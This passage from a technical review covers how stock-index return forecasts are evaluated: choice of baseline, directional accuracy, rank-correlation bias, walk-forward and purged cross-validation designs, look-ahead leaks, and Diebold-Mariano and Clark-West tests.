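$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2} .$$

The forecast $\hat r_t$ comes from a regression fitted on data through period $t-1$, and $\bar r_t$ is the average return through the same period. A positive value means that the regression had a lower mean squared error than the historical mean. Campbell and Thompson computed the mean from returns going back to 1871, although many of their predictors begin decades later. They accepted the advantage this gives the historical mean because a real forecaster would also have had the longer record.

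A model with no skill should score slightly below zero on average, because errors in estimating its coefficients make its forecasts worse. One useless predictor fitted on 20 years of monthly data, the shortest history that Campbell and Thompson allowed before a first forecast, raises squared error by about 0.4%. The increase shrinks as data accumulate.

If the baseline is a forecast of zero return, R-squared is 1 minus the square of the RMSE ratio, apart from a small difference between measuring errors in returns and in index points. A ratio of 1.015 gives an R-squared of about −3%. According to *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), the convention is to use the zero baseline for individual stocks and the historical mean for a market index.

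When the benchmark is a forecast of zero, an index's drift alone can produce a respectable R-squared. At the S&P 500's recent pace, the price rises by about 1% a month with a standard deviation of about 4.4%, so a constant forecast of 1% would have an R-squared of about 5% against zero without distinguishing good months from bad ones. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports R-squared against both zero and the historical mean for monthly returns on 17 industry portfolios. The scores were generally lower against the historical mean, though the ranking of the models was much the same. For daily returns, drift alone gives an R-squared of only about 0.25% against zero, so the choice of benchmark matters less.

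### Directional accuracy

Directional accuracy is the share of days on which the forecast has the right sign. A score above 50% does not by itself show skill, because the S&P 500 rises more often than it falls. Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025) reports that 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024 were up days. The share was 59.7% in 2019 and 43.0% in 2022. A model with 55% accuracy would have done worse in 2019 than a forecast of "up" every day. In 2022 it would have beaten that forecast by 12 points but done worse than a forecast of "down" every day.

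A model's own mix of forecasts also matters. If the index rises on a share $p$ of days and an unskilled model forecasts a rise on a share $q$, its expected accuracy is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) .$$

With $p = 0.537$ and $q = 0.8$, that is 52.2%. The Chinese bond study handles this well by reporting the actual shares of rises and falls and the accuracy of always forecasting the more common direction.

The link between accuracy and correlation is simple if returns and forecasts follow a joint bell curve with zero mean. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) derives

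$$\mathrm{DA} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between forecast and actual returns. A correlation of 0.06, like those that Fama found in some Dow stocks, gives 51.9%. That is real information about the next day, yet as a sign forecast it is less accurate than always saying "up".

The formula also gives a reference value for forecasts that already contain part of the answer. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, forecast whether SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, would close above the previous day's close. Over the 800 trading days ending in March 2024, always forecasting a rise was right on 52.57% of days, repeating the previous day's direction on 50.25%, and random guessing on 49.94%. A logistic regression was right on 71.09%.

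But the regression's inputs included the day's opening price, as Chen states, so the model had already seen the overnight part of the move it was forecasting. If the overnight part accounts for 25% of the variance of the full move, its correlation with the full move is 0.5, and a rule that copies its sign is right on 67% of days. At 38% of the variance, the rule is right on 71%. Chen did not include this rule among the baselines, so the result does not show how well the regression forecast the hours after the open.

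The same overlap probably explains a pattern in Chen's results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its accuracy rose from 58.4% on all days to 72.7% on the 154 days when it forecast a move of more than 1%. Many of those days presumably opened far from the previous close. Accuracy reached 100% for forecasts above 3%, but there were only five.

Monthly averages create a similar overlap. Some index series record the average of a month's daily closes instead of the last one. If daily prices follow a random walk, a month's last close forecasts the next month's average better than that month's own average does, with an RMSE about 29% lower. Forecasting a rise whenever the last close is above the month's average gets the direction right about 75% of the time. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, found this effect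 in exchange rates for almost every country. Using the end-of-month value improved directional accuracy by up to 40%, and the paper suggests that the usual baseline, the last monthly average, may have been too easy to beat.

### Good direction, poor error

Papers often report a model with 55% directional accuracy and an error no better than no change. The two results are compatible. Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R^2 and Directional Accuracy*, shows that if a model's chance of being right does not depend on the size of the move, the best possible R-squared against no change is

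$$R^2 = \kappa\,(2\,\mathrm{DA} - 1)^2 .$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the shape of the return distribution. It is about 0.64 for a bell curve, and Zhang estimates it at 0.55 for the S&P 500, whose tails are fatter. With Zhang's estimate, an accuracy of 55% gives an R-squared of 0.55%, and 60% gives 2.2%. On Sitaula and Opitz's test days, 60% accuracy would have lowered the RMSE only from 53.16 to about 52.6. The 53.7% accuracy of always forecasting a rise corresponds to an R-squared of 0.3%, close to the 0.25% from knowing the drift.

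To collect even this small gain, the model has to forecast very small moves. Suppose it forecasts a move of size $m$ every day and is right with probability $p$. Its expected squared error is lower than that of no change only if

$$m < 2(2p-1)\,\mathbb{E}|r| .$$

At 55% accuracy, the forecast move $m$ must be less than a fifth of the average daily move to give a lower RMSE than a no-change forecast. A model that forecasts moves of realistic size will therefore have a higher RMSE than no change, even though it is right about direction more often than not. Zhang's simulations produced negative R-squared values for this reason. Some optimally scaled forecasts also had negative values, because their correct forecasts happened to fall on quiet days. A negative R-squared is therefore weak evidence against a model that forecasts direction. An R-squared of several per cent on daily data would be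 remarkable.

### Neural networks against no change on the S&P 500

Sitaula and Opitz's study is a useful test of these scores because it reports the no-change forecast beside every model. Their data run from January 2006 to July 2025. They trained the models on about the first 3,840 days, to around September 2021, and tested them on the next 966. Each model forecast the next day's close from nine inputs: the latest close, five market and economic series such as the VIX index of expected volatility, and three technical indicators computed from past prices.

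The researchers compared the linear regressions with two kinds of recurrent neural network, the plain version (RNN) and the LSTM. Both processed the last five days of data one day at a time. The researchers tried 12 designs of each kind, from a single layer of 10 units to three layers, and used the last tenth of the training data to choose settings such as the learning rate. They then trained every design 30 times from different random starting points, for a total of 720 networks.

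| Forecast | Design | Average RMSE (± standard deviation across runs) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 53.16 | 0.817% |
| RNN, several layers | 100, 50 and 20 units | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 0.837% |
| LSTM, one layer | 30 units | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 0.843% |
| LSTM, several layers | 150 and 100 units | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 0.847% |
| Linear regression | Lasso, which drops weak inputs | 54.63 | 0.864% |
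| RNN, one layer | 50 units | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 0.881% |

All 24 designs had a higher average RMSE than the no-change forecast. The best was 0.81 points worse, and the worst, a single-layer RNN with 150 units, averaged 58.79. The best network's RMSE is 54.62 ± 0.64 at one point in the paper's text, but 53.97 in the results table, the comparison of model families and a later check with ten networks. Both figures are higher than the no-change forecast's RMSE.

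The comparison slightly favours the networks, because Sitaula and Opitz picked the best design of each family by its error on the test days. Averaging the forecasts of ten networks also lowered the error a little, to an RMSE of 53.71 for the three-layer RNN and 53.90 for the LSTM. Both were still above the no-change forecast's 53.16, though the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The result covers one index, one period and one set of inputs, and the networks forecast the index's level instead of its return.

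### Three ways to report a lower error

Sitaula and Opitz then asked why earlier papers had reported much lower errors. They blame smoothed test data, the lack of a no-change forecast as a baseline, and the reporting of the best run.

Researchers often smooth prices with wavelets, a method that separates a series into slow and fast movements and shrinks the fast ones. It is legitimate to train on smoothed prices and score against real ones, but not to score against smoothed prices, because smoothing removes much of the daily movement that makes forecasting hard. Suppose, for example, that the index is a random walk and the target for tomorrow is the average of today's, tomorrow's and the following day's closes. Repeating today's close takes no skill, but its RMSE would be 25% lower than against real closes, falling from 53.16 points to about 40. If the input is smoothed in the same way, repeating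 its latest value takes no skill either but gives about 31, partly because that value already includes tomorrow's close.

If the comparison left out the no-change forecast, the best networks above would look like progress because they beat the linear regressions.

When a researcher reports only the best of 30 runs whose errors follow a bell curve, the reported error is on average about two standard deviations below the mean. For the 30-unit LSTM, that is about 52.9 points, which is lower than the no-change forecast's error, although the average run's error was 0.90 points above it. Sitaula and Opitz found such a gap among their 180 single-layer RNN runs, where the best run had an RMSE of 52.99 but no design averaged below 56.16.

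The reported RMSE of 34 for the three practices combined is an estimate, since no test combined them. No experiment supports the range of 10 to 20 points for smoothing either, though the three-day average suggests that it is reasonable. On real closes, an RMSE of 34 would be extraordinarily low. With Zhang's $\kappa$ of 0.55, a forecaster who called the direction of every day correctly and scaled each forecast to the expected volatility would still have an RMSE of about 36.

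### The information coefficient

Researchers who forecast returns for many shares usually care about which will do better, so they score the ranking. The information coefficient, or IC, is the correlation between forecast and actual returns, and the rank IC is the same correlation computed on ranks:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \mathrm{Corr}(\hat r_i, r_i), \qquad \mathrm{RankIC} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(\hat r_i), \mathrm{rank}(r_i)\big).$$

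In the usual form, $i$ runs over shares on a single date. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) computes the IC at each forecast time across at least twenty shares, then averages over the times in a day and over days. It multiplies the result by 100, so an IC of 1.90% is a correlation of 0.019. That corresponds to a directional accuracy of about 50.6% under the arcsine formula.

An unskilled ranking has an expected IC of zero in this form. Multiplying every forecast by ten doesn't change the IC, so a model with a positive IC can still have a very poor error ratio. The no-change forecast has no IC, because it gives every share the same forecast and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

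An index is a single series, so there are no other assets to rank it against on a given date, and researchers have to correlate forecasts with outcomes over time instead. *FinTSB* (2025), a benchmark for financial forecasting, computes this correlation for each asset and then averages across assets. Others pool all forecasts into one correlation. Upadhyay found that ranking the forecasts made within one day can give a high score to a rule with no skill.

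### A rank correlation that random prices produce

Upadhyay forecast the next 30 minutes at twelve fixed times each day, every half hour from 10:00 to 15:30. The within-day rank IC is the rank correlation between each day's twelve forecasts and the outcomes, averaged over days. On Nasdaq-100 futures in 2023 and 2024, Kronos-small scored +0.188, which would be exceptionally high in finance. The same forecasts had a pooled rank IC of −0.032 and, as noted above, an error 1.72 times that of a no-change forecast.

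Upadhyay then scored a trivial rule that forecasts the price will return to its average over the last 400 minutes. The rule scored +0.348 at 30 minutes and +0.604 at 120 minutes, but its pooled rank ICs were slightly negative. Kronos-small's forecasts had a correlation of 0.857 with the rule's.

A rule that makes two forecasts a day, each equal to minus the current price, shows the cause. Suppose the price is 100 at the first forecast and 101 at the second. The first forecast, −100, is higher than the second, −101. The first outcome was a rise of 1, and the second, which is still to come, averages zero. If the price had instead fallen to 99, the first forecast would have been lower than the second, and the first outcome would have been a loss. In both cases the order of the forecasts tends to match the order of the outcomes, although neither forecast contains any information about the move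 that followed it.

With $n$ forecasts a day, one-step outcomes and independent price changes of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected covariance within the day is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cov}] = \frac{\sigma^2 (n-1)}{2n} .$$

Each forecast is uncorrelated with its own outcome, so the covariance comes entirely from subtracting the day's averages. The day's average forecast includes prices from later in the day, which contain the earlier outcomes. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of an earlier outcome and a later forecast, each with an expected product of $-\sigma^2$. Dividing their sum by $n^2$ and subtracting the result gives a covariance of $(n-1)\sigma^2/(2n)$. This is $\sigma^2/4$ for $n = 2$ and $0.46\sigma^2$ for $n = 12$, where the correlation is roughly 0.34.

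The formula covers only ordinary covariance and this one rule, so Upadhyay used simulation to estimate the 400-minute rule's rank IC. On 40,000 simulated days of a random walk with constant volatility, the rule scored +0.303 at 30 minutes. Upadhyay also took the actual one-minute returns and gave each a random sign, which keeps the pattern of busy and quiet periods but removes any information about direction. Over 200 repetitions, the rule averaged +0.331, about 95% of the +0.348 it scored on the real prices, and 9% of the repetitions matched or exceeded the real score. The remaining 5% of the real score could be a small real effect or chance.

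The distortion can also lower a model's score. A rule that expects the last hour's move to continue scored −0.119 at 30 minutes on real prices and −0.134 with random signs. Anyone who compared the two rules by within-day rank IC would conclude that prices revert to their average, even with random data.

Longer windows reduce the bias but don't remove it. For the rule whose forecast is minus the price, the correlation is about $1.2/\sqrt{n}$ for large $n$, which is still 0.08 for a year of daily forecasts. Averaging such correlations over many assets, as FinTSB does, would not reduce the bias, because it has the same sign for each asset. The bias could also raise the score of a model that tends to forecast lower returns when the index is high, though to a lesser extent.

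The Kronos developers' main score instead compares the forecast and actual price paths within a single forecast. In Upadhyay's simulations, this score averaged about zero for rules with no skill, but it is undefined for a no-change forecast because the forecast path is flat. Upadhyay recommends pooling rank correlations over all forecasts, or computing them across assets at a fixed time, and reporting a no-change or random-sign result alongside.

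## Which test designs keep future information out?

Later data distorted the within-day ranking that Upadhyay examined. They can also enter a test through the choice of training days, the scaling of the inputs or the date assigned to an economic figure. A sound test design has to keep them out at each of these points, starting with how the researcher divides the history into training and test periods.

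### Dividing the history

In a *chronological split*, the researcher fits the model on data from before a certain date and forecasts the period after it. Sitaula and Opitz split their data at September 2021. The method needs only one fit, but the training data becomes more out of date as the test goes on. By the last test day, their networks' most recent training data was almost four years old.

A *walk-forward test* refits the model as the test moves forward in time. The researcher fits the model on the data up to a date, forecasts the next block (a day, a month or a year), moves the date to the end of that block and repeats. After the last block, the researcher pools the errors from all the blocks. An expanding window keeps all past data at each refit, while a rolling window drops the oldest. With 20 years of data, the designs compare as follows.

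| Design | Training data | Test period | Fits | Training data later than the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chronological split | First 16 years | 4 years | 1 | None |
| Expanding window, yearly refits | 10 to 19 years, 14.5 on average | 10 years | 10 | None |
| Rolling window, yearly refits | Latest 10 years | 10 years | 10 | None |
| Five-fold cross-validation in blocks | 16 years | 20 years | 5 | In four of the five fits |

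If a test covers the last half of the history, its first forecast can use at most the first half for training. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) compares how much of the history the standard designs use for training and testing. In three of them, the smallest training share and the test share add up to no more than 1. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, trains on at least 0.8 of the history and tests on all of it, for a total of 1.8, but only by training on data from after the test.

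A longer test gives a less noisy score. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{Y}$ over $Y$ years, so a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of zero has about a one in six chance of scoring above 0.5 over four years, and about one in eighteen over ten.

Refitting takes computing time, especially for neural networks. Refitting all of Sitaula and Opitz's 720 networks on each test day would have taken 695,520 training runs. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk could refit ARIMA daily because each refit takes little time.

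The choice between expanding and rolling windows depends on how fast the market changes. Suppose a forecaster estimates the expected daily return as the average of the last $n$ returns, and the true expected return follows a random walk whose daily steps have variance $q$. The error variance of the estimate is then about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{q\,n}{3} .$$

A longer window makes the estimate of the expected return less noisy but more out of date. The best window is $n = \sigma\sqrt{3/q}$ days, where $\sigma$ is the daily volatility and $q$ is the variance of the day-to-day change in the expected daily return. With a daily volatility of 0.95% and an expected annual return that wanders by about five percentage points a year, that is roughly 1,300 days, or a little over five years. If the expected return never changes, the best window is the whole history. A one-year window estimates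 the annual return with a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

### Choosing settings before the test

Refitting updates a model's coefficients, but a researcher also has to choose the penalty in a ridge regression, the size of a network and the list of predictors. The test data must not influence these choices, just as they must not influence the choice of an ARIMA model's order.

The standard way to keep future information out of model selection is *nested tuning*. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) describes it with three consecutive windows. The researcher fits every candidate model on the training window, picks the best on the validation window, and runs it unchanged on the test window. Then all three windows move forward and the process repeats. With eight years for training, two for validation and one for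 testing, 20 years of data give ten years of test results. The validation score should use the same trading rule and costs as the test, because the model with the lowest forecast error may not produce the best trading results.

*KellyBoost* (2026), which builds portfolios with decision trees, used separate periods for selection and evaluation. It chose settings and predictors on data from February 2003 to December 2012, then measured performance once, from January 2013 to July 2026, refitting every 21 trading days on past data only. The paper calls its selection procedure a purged walk-forward, but the training sets included data from after each test day, so that name does not guarantee that a design respects time order. The paper acknowledges the use of later data and uses the selection scores only to rank candidates, not to report performance.

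The last safeguard is a hold-out set on which the researcher tests the model once, after making every choice. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to change the model and test it again, the hold-out set has become validation data, and only new data can replace it. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017) calls hold-out tests unreliable for investment backtests in general. Readers usually can't tell how many times a researcher looked at the hold-out period. Researchers who lived through that period also know roughly how the index moved, including events such as the March 2020 crash, and this can influence their choices before they run the test.

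Hindsight also affects which predictors a researcher tries. *Real Time ML* (2024) gives the example of asset growth, which became known as a predictor of share returns only when academics published on it in the 2000s. A backtest that lets an investor use this predictor in the 1980s uses future information, even if the model trains only on data from before each forecast.

Scoring candidates on out-of-sample data doesn't remove selection bias if the researcher then picks the highest score. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, describe this for the search tool of their company, Minerva. By default the tool evolves 50 candidate settings over 20 generations. It can score each one on held-out data, but the winning score is still the highest of many noisy estimates, so luck probably inflates it. The authors grade the winners with a separate score based on five statistical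 checks. Their test of that score is a good example of how to use a hold-out, because they ran it once, under a plan fixed in advance, on market data they had not used to develop the score. The score's rank correlation with later results was 0.013, with a p-value of 0.40. Few strategies in that sample had any real advantage to detect, so this is only weak evidence against the score.

### When cross-validation is defensible

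In $k$-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into $k$ parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the others. This uses every observation for testing, which is attractive when data are scarce. In the shuffled version, the researcher assigns days to parts at random, so the days just before and after a test day are usually in the training data.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo showed in 2018 that cross-validation with randomly shuffled examples is valid for models that forecast a series only from its own past values, provided their errors are uncorrelated. Each training example pairs a few past values with the next value. If the model includes enough past values, its error on one day is unrelated to its errors on neighbouring days, so shuffling the examples doesn't leak information into the test. If it includes too few, the errors of neighbouring days are related,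 and training on those days gives the model information about the test value. Researchers can check for this by testing the model's errors for correlation. The result also assumes that the relationship between past and future values stays the same over time, because cross-validation trains on later data as well as earlier data.

Nikolopoulos used a penalised linear regression to forecast the daily volatility of SPY from past volatility and past returns. Its R-squared was almost the same with random folds (0.212) as in a walk-forward test (0.211). But the first score was estimated within the training data and the second comes from the later hold-out period, so a difference between the periods could hide an advantage from shuffling.

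Shuffling seriously overstates forecast accuracy when the targets overlap. Suppose a researcher forecasts the return over the next 20 trading days, every day. Monday's and Tuesday's targets share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95 if the index follows a random walk. Copying a neighbouring day's target would then give an R-squared of about 90% with no forecasting ability. In shuffled five-fold cross-validation, 96% of test days have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

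A model can exploit this even if the date isn't an input. A slow-moving input such as an interest rate or the index level is nearly the same on neighbouring days, so a decision tree will often group a test day with nearby training days and average their targets. Flexible models benefit most, so this also distorts their comparison with a linear baseline.

### Purging and embargo

Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative investor, popularised two ways to limit leakage between training and test data in his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. *Purging* removes training examples whose targets overlap in time with those of the test block. An *embargo* also removes some training examples after the block, because their inputs may include data from the test period.

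With 20-day returns, an example dated day $t$ has a target covering days $t+1$ to $t+20$. If the first test example is dated $s$, the targets of training examples dated $s-19$ to $s-1$ overlap its target, so the researcher drops those 19. A real forecaster on day $s$ wouldn't know those returns yet. A walk-forward test needs a gap only before the test block, because no training data come after it. Dropping 19 days from ten years of data loses little, but a target of one-year returns would need a gap of 251 days.

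The gap between training and test data should be the same length in every block. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) sets it in advance so that it can't be tuned to improve the results, and also uses it to guard against positions that carry over from the training window into the test. In *The GT-Score*, Sheppert (2026) left 30 days between four-year training windows and two-year validation windows, and moved both forward a year at a time. This gave nine splits between 2014 and 2024, but consecutive validation windows share a year, so the nine results come from about ten years of data, enough for roughly five windows that don't overlap.

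Purging removes the overlap between training and test targets, but purged cross-validation still trains models on data from after the test period. For example, a model tested on 2012 also trains on data from 2013 and later.

### The simulated comparison of designs

López de Prado also proposed *combinatorial purged cross-validation*, which produces several test histories from one dataset. The researcher divides the data into, say, six blocks and holds out each possible pair in turn, which gives 15 splits, with purging and an embargo at each boundary between training and test data. Each block is in the test set in five of the splits, so the forecasts can be assembled into five complete histories.

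Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024) compared the combinatorial method with ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation and walk-forward testing on simulated prices. One measure was the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the settings that did best in-sample fall below the median of all candidates out-of-sample. The combinatorial method performed best, while walk-forward testing did poorly and its results varied more over time. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) reports this finding but still calls walk-forward testing the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

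The two positions are compatible because choosing a model and estimating its future performance are different tasks. Averaging over five histories makes each candidate's score less noisy, so the choice depends less on luck. But a simulated market follows the same rules throughout, so its later data are a fair guide to its earlier data. In a real market whose rules change, training on later data gives the model an advantage that no forecaster had. The simulation is therefore good evidence for using the combinatorial method to choose a model, but weaker evidence for treating its scores as the performance to expect. *KellyBoost* separates the two tasks in much this way. The closest thing to a later check on real data is the sealed test by Santoni and colleagues, whose search tool uses combinatorial cross-validation, but it tested their grading score and not the method itself.

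### Leaks that survive a correct split

A single leak of future information can account for a strategy's apparent gain. Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira predicted the errors in analysts' earnings forecasts with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Trading on the predictions appeared to earn 1.54% a month beyond the reward for known risks. In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) removed a look-ahead bias from the forecasts, and the gain disappeared. Linear models then forecast just as accurately as the random forest.

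*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of several leaks separately. It used daily prices and trading volumes for 439 shares from the S&P 500 and 186 from China's CSI 300, with yearly walk-forward tests from 2016 to 2024. In the clean version, the models ranked shares using data up to one day's close, and the simulated portfolio bought the top tenth at the next day's open. The Sharpe ratios in this version ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. The study then introduced one leak at a time and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the average change in the Sharpe ratio across four nonlinear models.

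| Leak | S&P 500 shares | CSI 300 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling inputs that reach three days into the future | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Signal from the full day's data, bought at that day's open | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Links between shares estimated partly from later returns | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Inputs scaled with full-sample averages | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Signal from the close, bought at the same close | +0.07 | +0.06 |

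The training data came before the test data in every run, but this correct split did not prevent the first two leaks, because both put the return that the portfolio was about to earn into the model's inputs. A Sharpe ratio above 10 is therefore a reason to check for this kind of error.

Full-sample scaling mattered little here, probably because shifting and stretching an input changes few rankings. Even so, the small leak is easy to avoid by fitting the scale on the training window. Selecting predictors on the full sample inflates test results far more. Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 columns of random numbers, keeps the ten most correlated with the index's return over all 1,000 days, fits a regression on the first 800 days and tests it on the last 200. The expected out-of-sample R-squared against a zero forecast is about 6%, although every predictor is noise, because the researcher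 used the test days to choose the predictors. If the researcher selects predictors using only the first 800 days, the expected R-squared is about −11%.

A backtest can use economic data before they were published. Databases usually date a month's US unemployment rate to the first of that month, but the March figure describes the week that includes 12 March, and the government normally publishes it in early April. A backtest that uses the figure from 1 March onward gives the model the result of a survey that nobody had yet conducted. Researchers should date each figure by its release. Many series also change after publication, as payroll figures do in each of the next two months and again in a yearly revision. Backtests should therefore use the values available on each forecast date, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps in its ALFRED archive.

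Applying today's index members to the past causes *survivorship bias*. Suppose half of an index's shares double and the other half lose 50% and drop out. The average return was 25%, but a backtest on the remaining members shows 100%. The published level of an index avoids this bias because its provider calculated it from the members at the time. The bias can arise when a researcher uses individual shares to build a portfolio or a predictor, such as the proportion of members trading above their recent average. Researchers can avoid it by using a dated list of members that includes shares that later left. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not fully reconstruct past membership, so their clean Sharpe ratios may be too high. The differences between their runs are less affected.

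A signal that uses the closing price can't be traded at that close, because the price isn't final until trading ends. The average gain from this leak was small in the table, where forecasts covered five or 20 days, but individual results varied from −0.31 to +0.48. A rule that bets on a next-day reversal could depend on the leak much more. The usual fix is to trade at the next open, or to compute the signal a few minutes before the close. Trading such a signal at the same day's open is a much larger error. When Zhang, Li and colleagues replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open, the Sharpe ratio of a leaky ridge regression on the American shares fell by 35 points in the 2024 test.

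None of these fixes helps if a pretrained model has already absorbed the test period from its training data.

### The split date is a choice too

A researcher who tries several split dates and reports the best one is searching for a good result, even if the model never changes. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) showed that this can greatly raise the rate of false discoveries, especially when the researcher considers short test periods. Suppose a researcher tests a useless model on the last 30% of the data and on the last 10%, and the model has a 5% chance of passing each test. The two results have a correlation of 0.58 because the shorter test period is part of the longer one. The model has about an 8.5% chance of passing at least one test, and that chance rises as the researcher tries more dates.

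Rossi and Inoue (2012) made the same argument about the length of the training window. Both papers propose tests that cover a range of choices and set a stricter threshold to account for searching among them.

The choice can matter a great deal. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested a rule that trades the price gap between PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares. The researchers chose the rule's settings on two years of data and tested them on the next year, and did this three times. The Sharpe ratios for the three test years were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50, and the ratio over all three was 0.64. A study that stopped after the first test year would have reported an excellent strategy. The second and third test years contained only one trade each, so they are weak evidence that the rule fails.

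*Continuous Timing Signals for Growth-Defensive Style Allocation* (2026) tested a rule for shifting money between growth and defensive shares from June 2018 to May 2026, and reports results for three ways of choosing the rule's settings. Updating the settings every 63 trading days on all past data gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.96 after costs. Using only the latest 252 days gave weaker results, and so did keeping the settings chosen in the first year.

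A researcher can avoid choosing the split with the best score by fixing the dates before seeing any results, or by reporting the score for every reasonable split. The starting day needs the same care, because a strategy that trades every 21 days could begin on any of 21 days. Averaging the results over all of them takes only extra computing time.

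## When is one forecast reliably better than another?

Two forecasts tested on the same days will almost always have different average errors, even if neither has any skill. To separate a real difference from luck, a researcher has to estimate how much the difference would vary from one test period to another. Economists have several tests for this, and the right one depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the forecasts' accuracy or the information they contain.

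### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each test day $t$, take the squared error of the new model and subtract that of the baseline:

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2 .$$

This is the loss differential, and it is positive on days when the baseline was closer. Absolute errors or trading losses also work, but the result then applies only to that kind of loss. The null hypothesis is that $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. Its average over $T$ days, $\bar d$, has variance

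$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_s\sum_t \mathrm{Cov}(d_s,d_t) \approx \frac{1}{T}\Big(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\Big),$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differentials $k$ days apart and $h$ is the forecast horizon. The expression in brackets is the long-run variance, $\omega^2$, and the test statistic is

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}} .$$

In a large sample, a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

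The sum stops at $h-1$ because consecutive $h$-day forecasts share $h-1$ days of price changes. One-day forecasts don't overlap, so researchers usually need only $\gamma_0$. At longer horizons the estimated covariances are noisy and can make the variance estimate negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. With two-day forecasts this happens if the sample correlation between consecutive differentials is below −0.5. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that negative estimates are common at realistic sample sizes. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, use a different approximation to the statistic's distribution, which gives the right rate of false positives even with few forecasts.

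The usual small-sample correction, which David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed in 1997, multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}{T}}$$

and compares it with Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. For 966 one-day forecasts the factor is 0.9995. For 40 monthly forecasts of the next 12 months it is 0.71, so a statistic of 2.5 shrinks to 1.8.

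### The S&P 500 networks against no change

Sitaula and Opitz applied this test, with the correction, to their two averages of ten neural networks. The table adds standard errors and intervals calculated from their figures.

| Ensemble | Average loss differential (squared points) | Standard error | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +79.5 | 58.9 | 1.35 | 0.178 | −1.3% to +6.9% |
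| RNN | +58.5 | 50.9 | 1.15 | 0.250 | −1.5% to +5.6% |

Both statistics favour the no-change forecast, but neither is large enough to reject equal accuracy. This doesn't show that the networks were as accurate as the no-change forecast. The LSTM's interval runs from a 1.3% improvement in squared error to a 6.9% deterioration, so the test can't rule out useful skill or a serious loss of accuracy. An improvement of 1.3% would be about five times the gain from knowing the drift exactly.

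Sitaula and Opitz attribute the result to low power, meaning the test had little chance of detecting a difference of this size. The LSTM's daily differential had a standard deviation of about 1,830 squared points, 23 times its average. If both stayed the same, the test statistic would need about 2,000 trading days, or eight years, to reach 1.96.

### Why the larger model is expected to lose

A baseline is nested in a model if setting some of the model's coefficients to zero gives the baseline. For example, a regression of returns on the dividend yield becomes the historical mean when the yield's coefficient is zero. If the true coefficient is zero, estimating it adds noise to the baseline's forecast, so the larger model has a higher expected squared error.

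When one model is a special case of another, the Diebold-Mariano test is biased against the larger model. Its null hypothesis is equal accuracy, but a larger model whose extra parameters are useless is less accurate on average, so the test rarely favours even a useful larger model. Much the same applies to a network that could have learned to copy the last close. Random forecast moves of about nine points a day would add about $9^2 = 81$ to the mean squared error, enough to account for the LSTM's whole deficit.

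Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this handicap. With $\hat y_{1,t}$ for the baseline's forecast and $\hat y_{2,t}$ for the larger model's, they compute

$$a_t = (y_t-\hat y_{1,t})^2 - \big[(y_t-\hat y_{2,t})^2 - (\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\big]$$

for each period and test whether its average is above zero. The last term is the squared gap between the two forecasts, which estimates the noise. Expanding the squares gives a simpler form:

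$$a_t = 2\,(y_t-\hat y_{1,t})(\hat y_{2,t}-\hat y_{1,t}) .$$

The test therefore measures whether the larger model's forecast tends to fall on the same side of the baseline forecast as the actual outcome. The distance between the two forecasts affects only how much weight each period receives.

Here is an example with four months of returns in per cent and a baseline that always forecasts 0.5.

| Month | Actual | Larger model | Baseline error² | Model error² | Gap² | $a_t$ |
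|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
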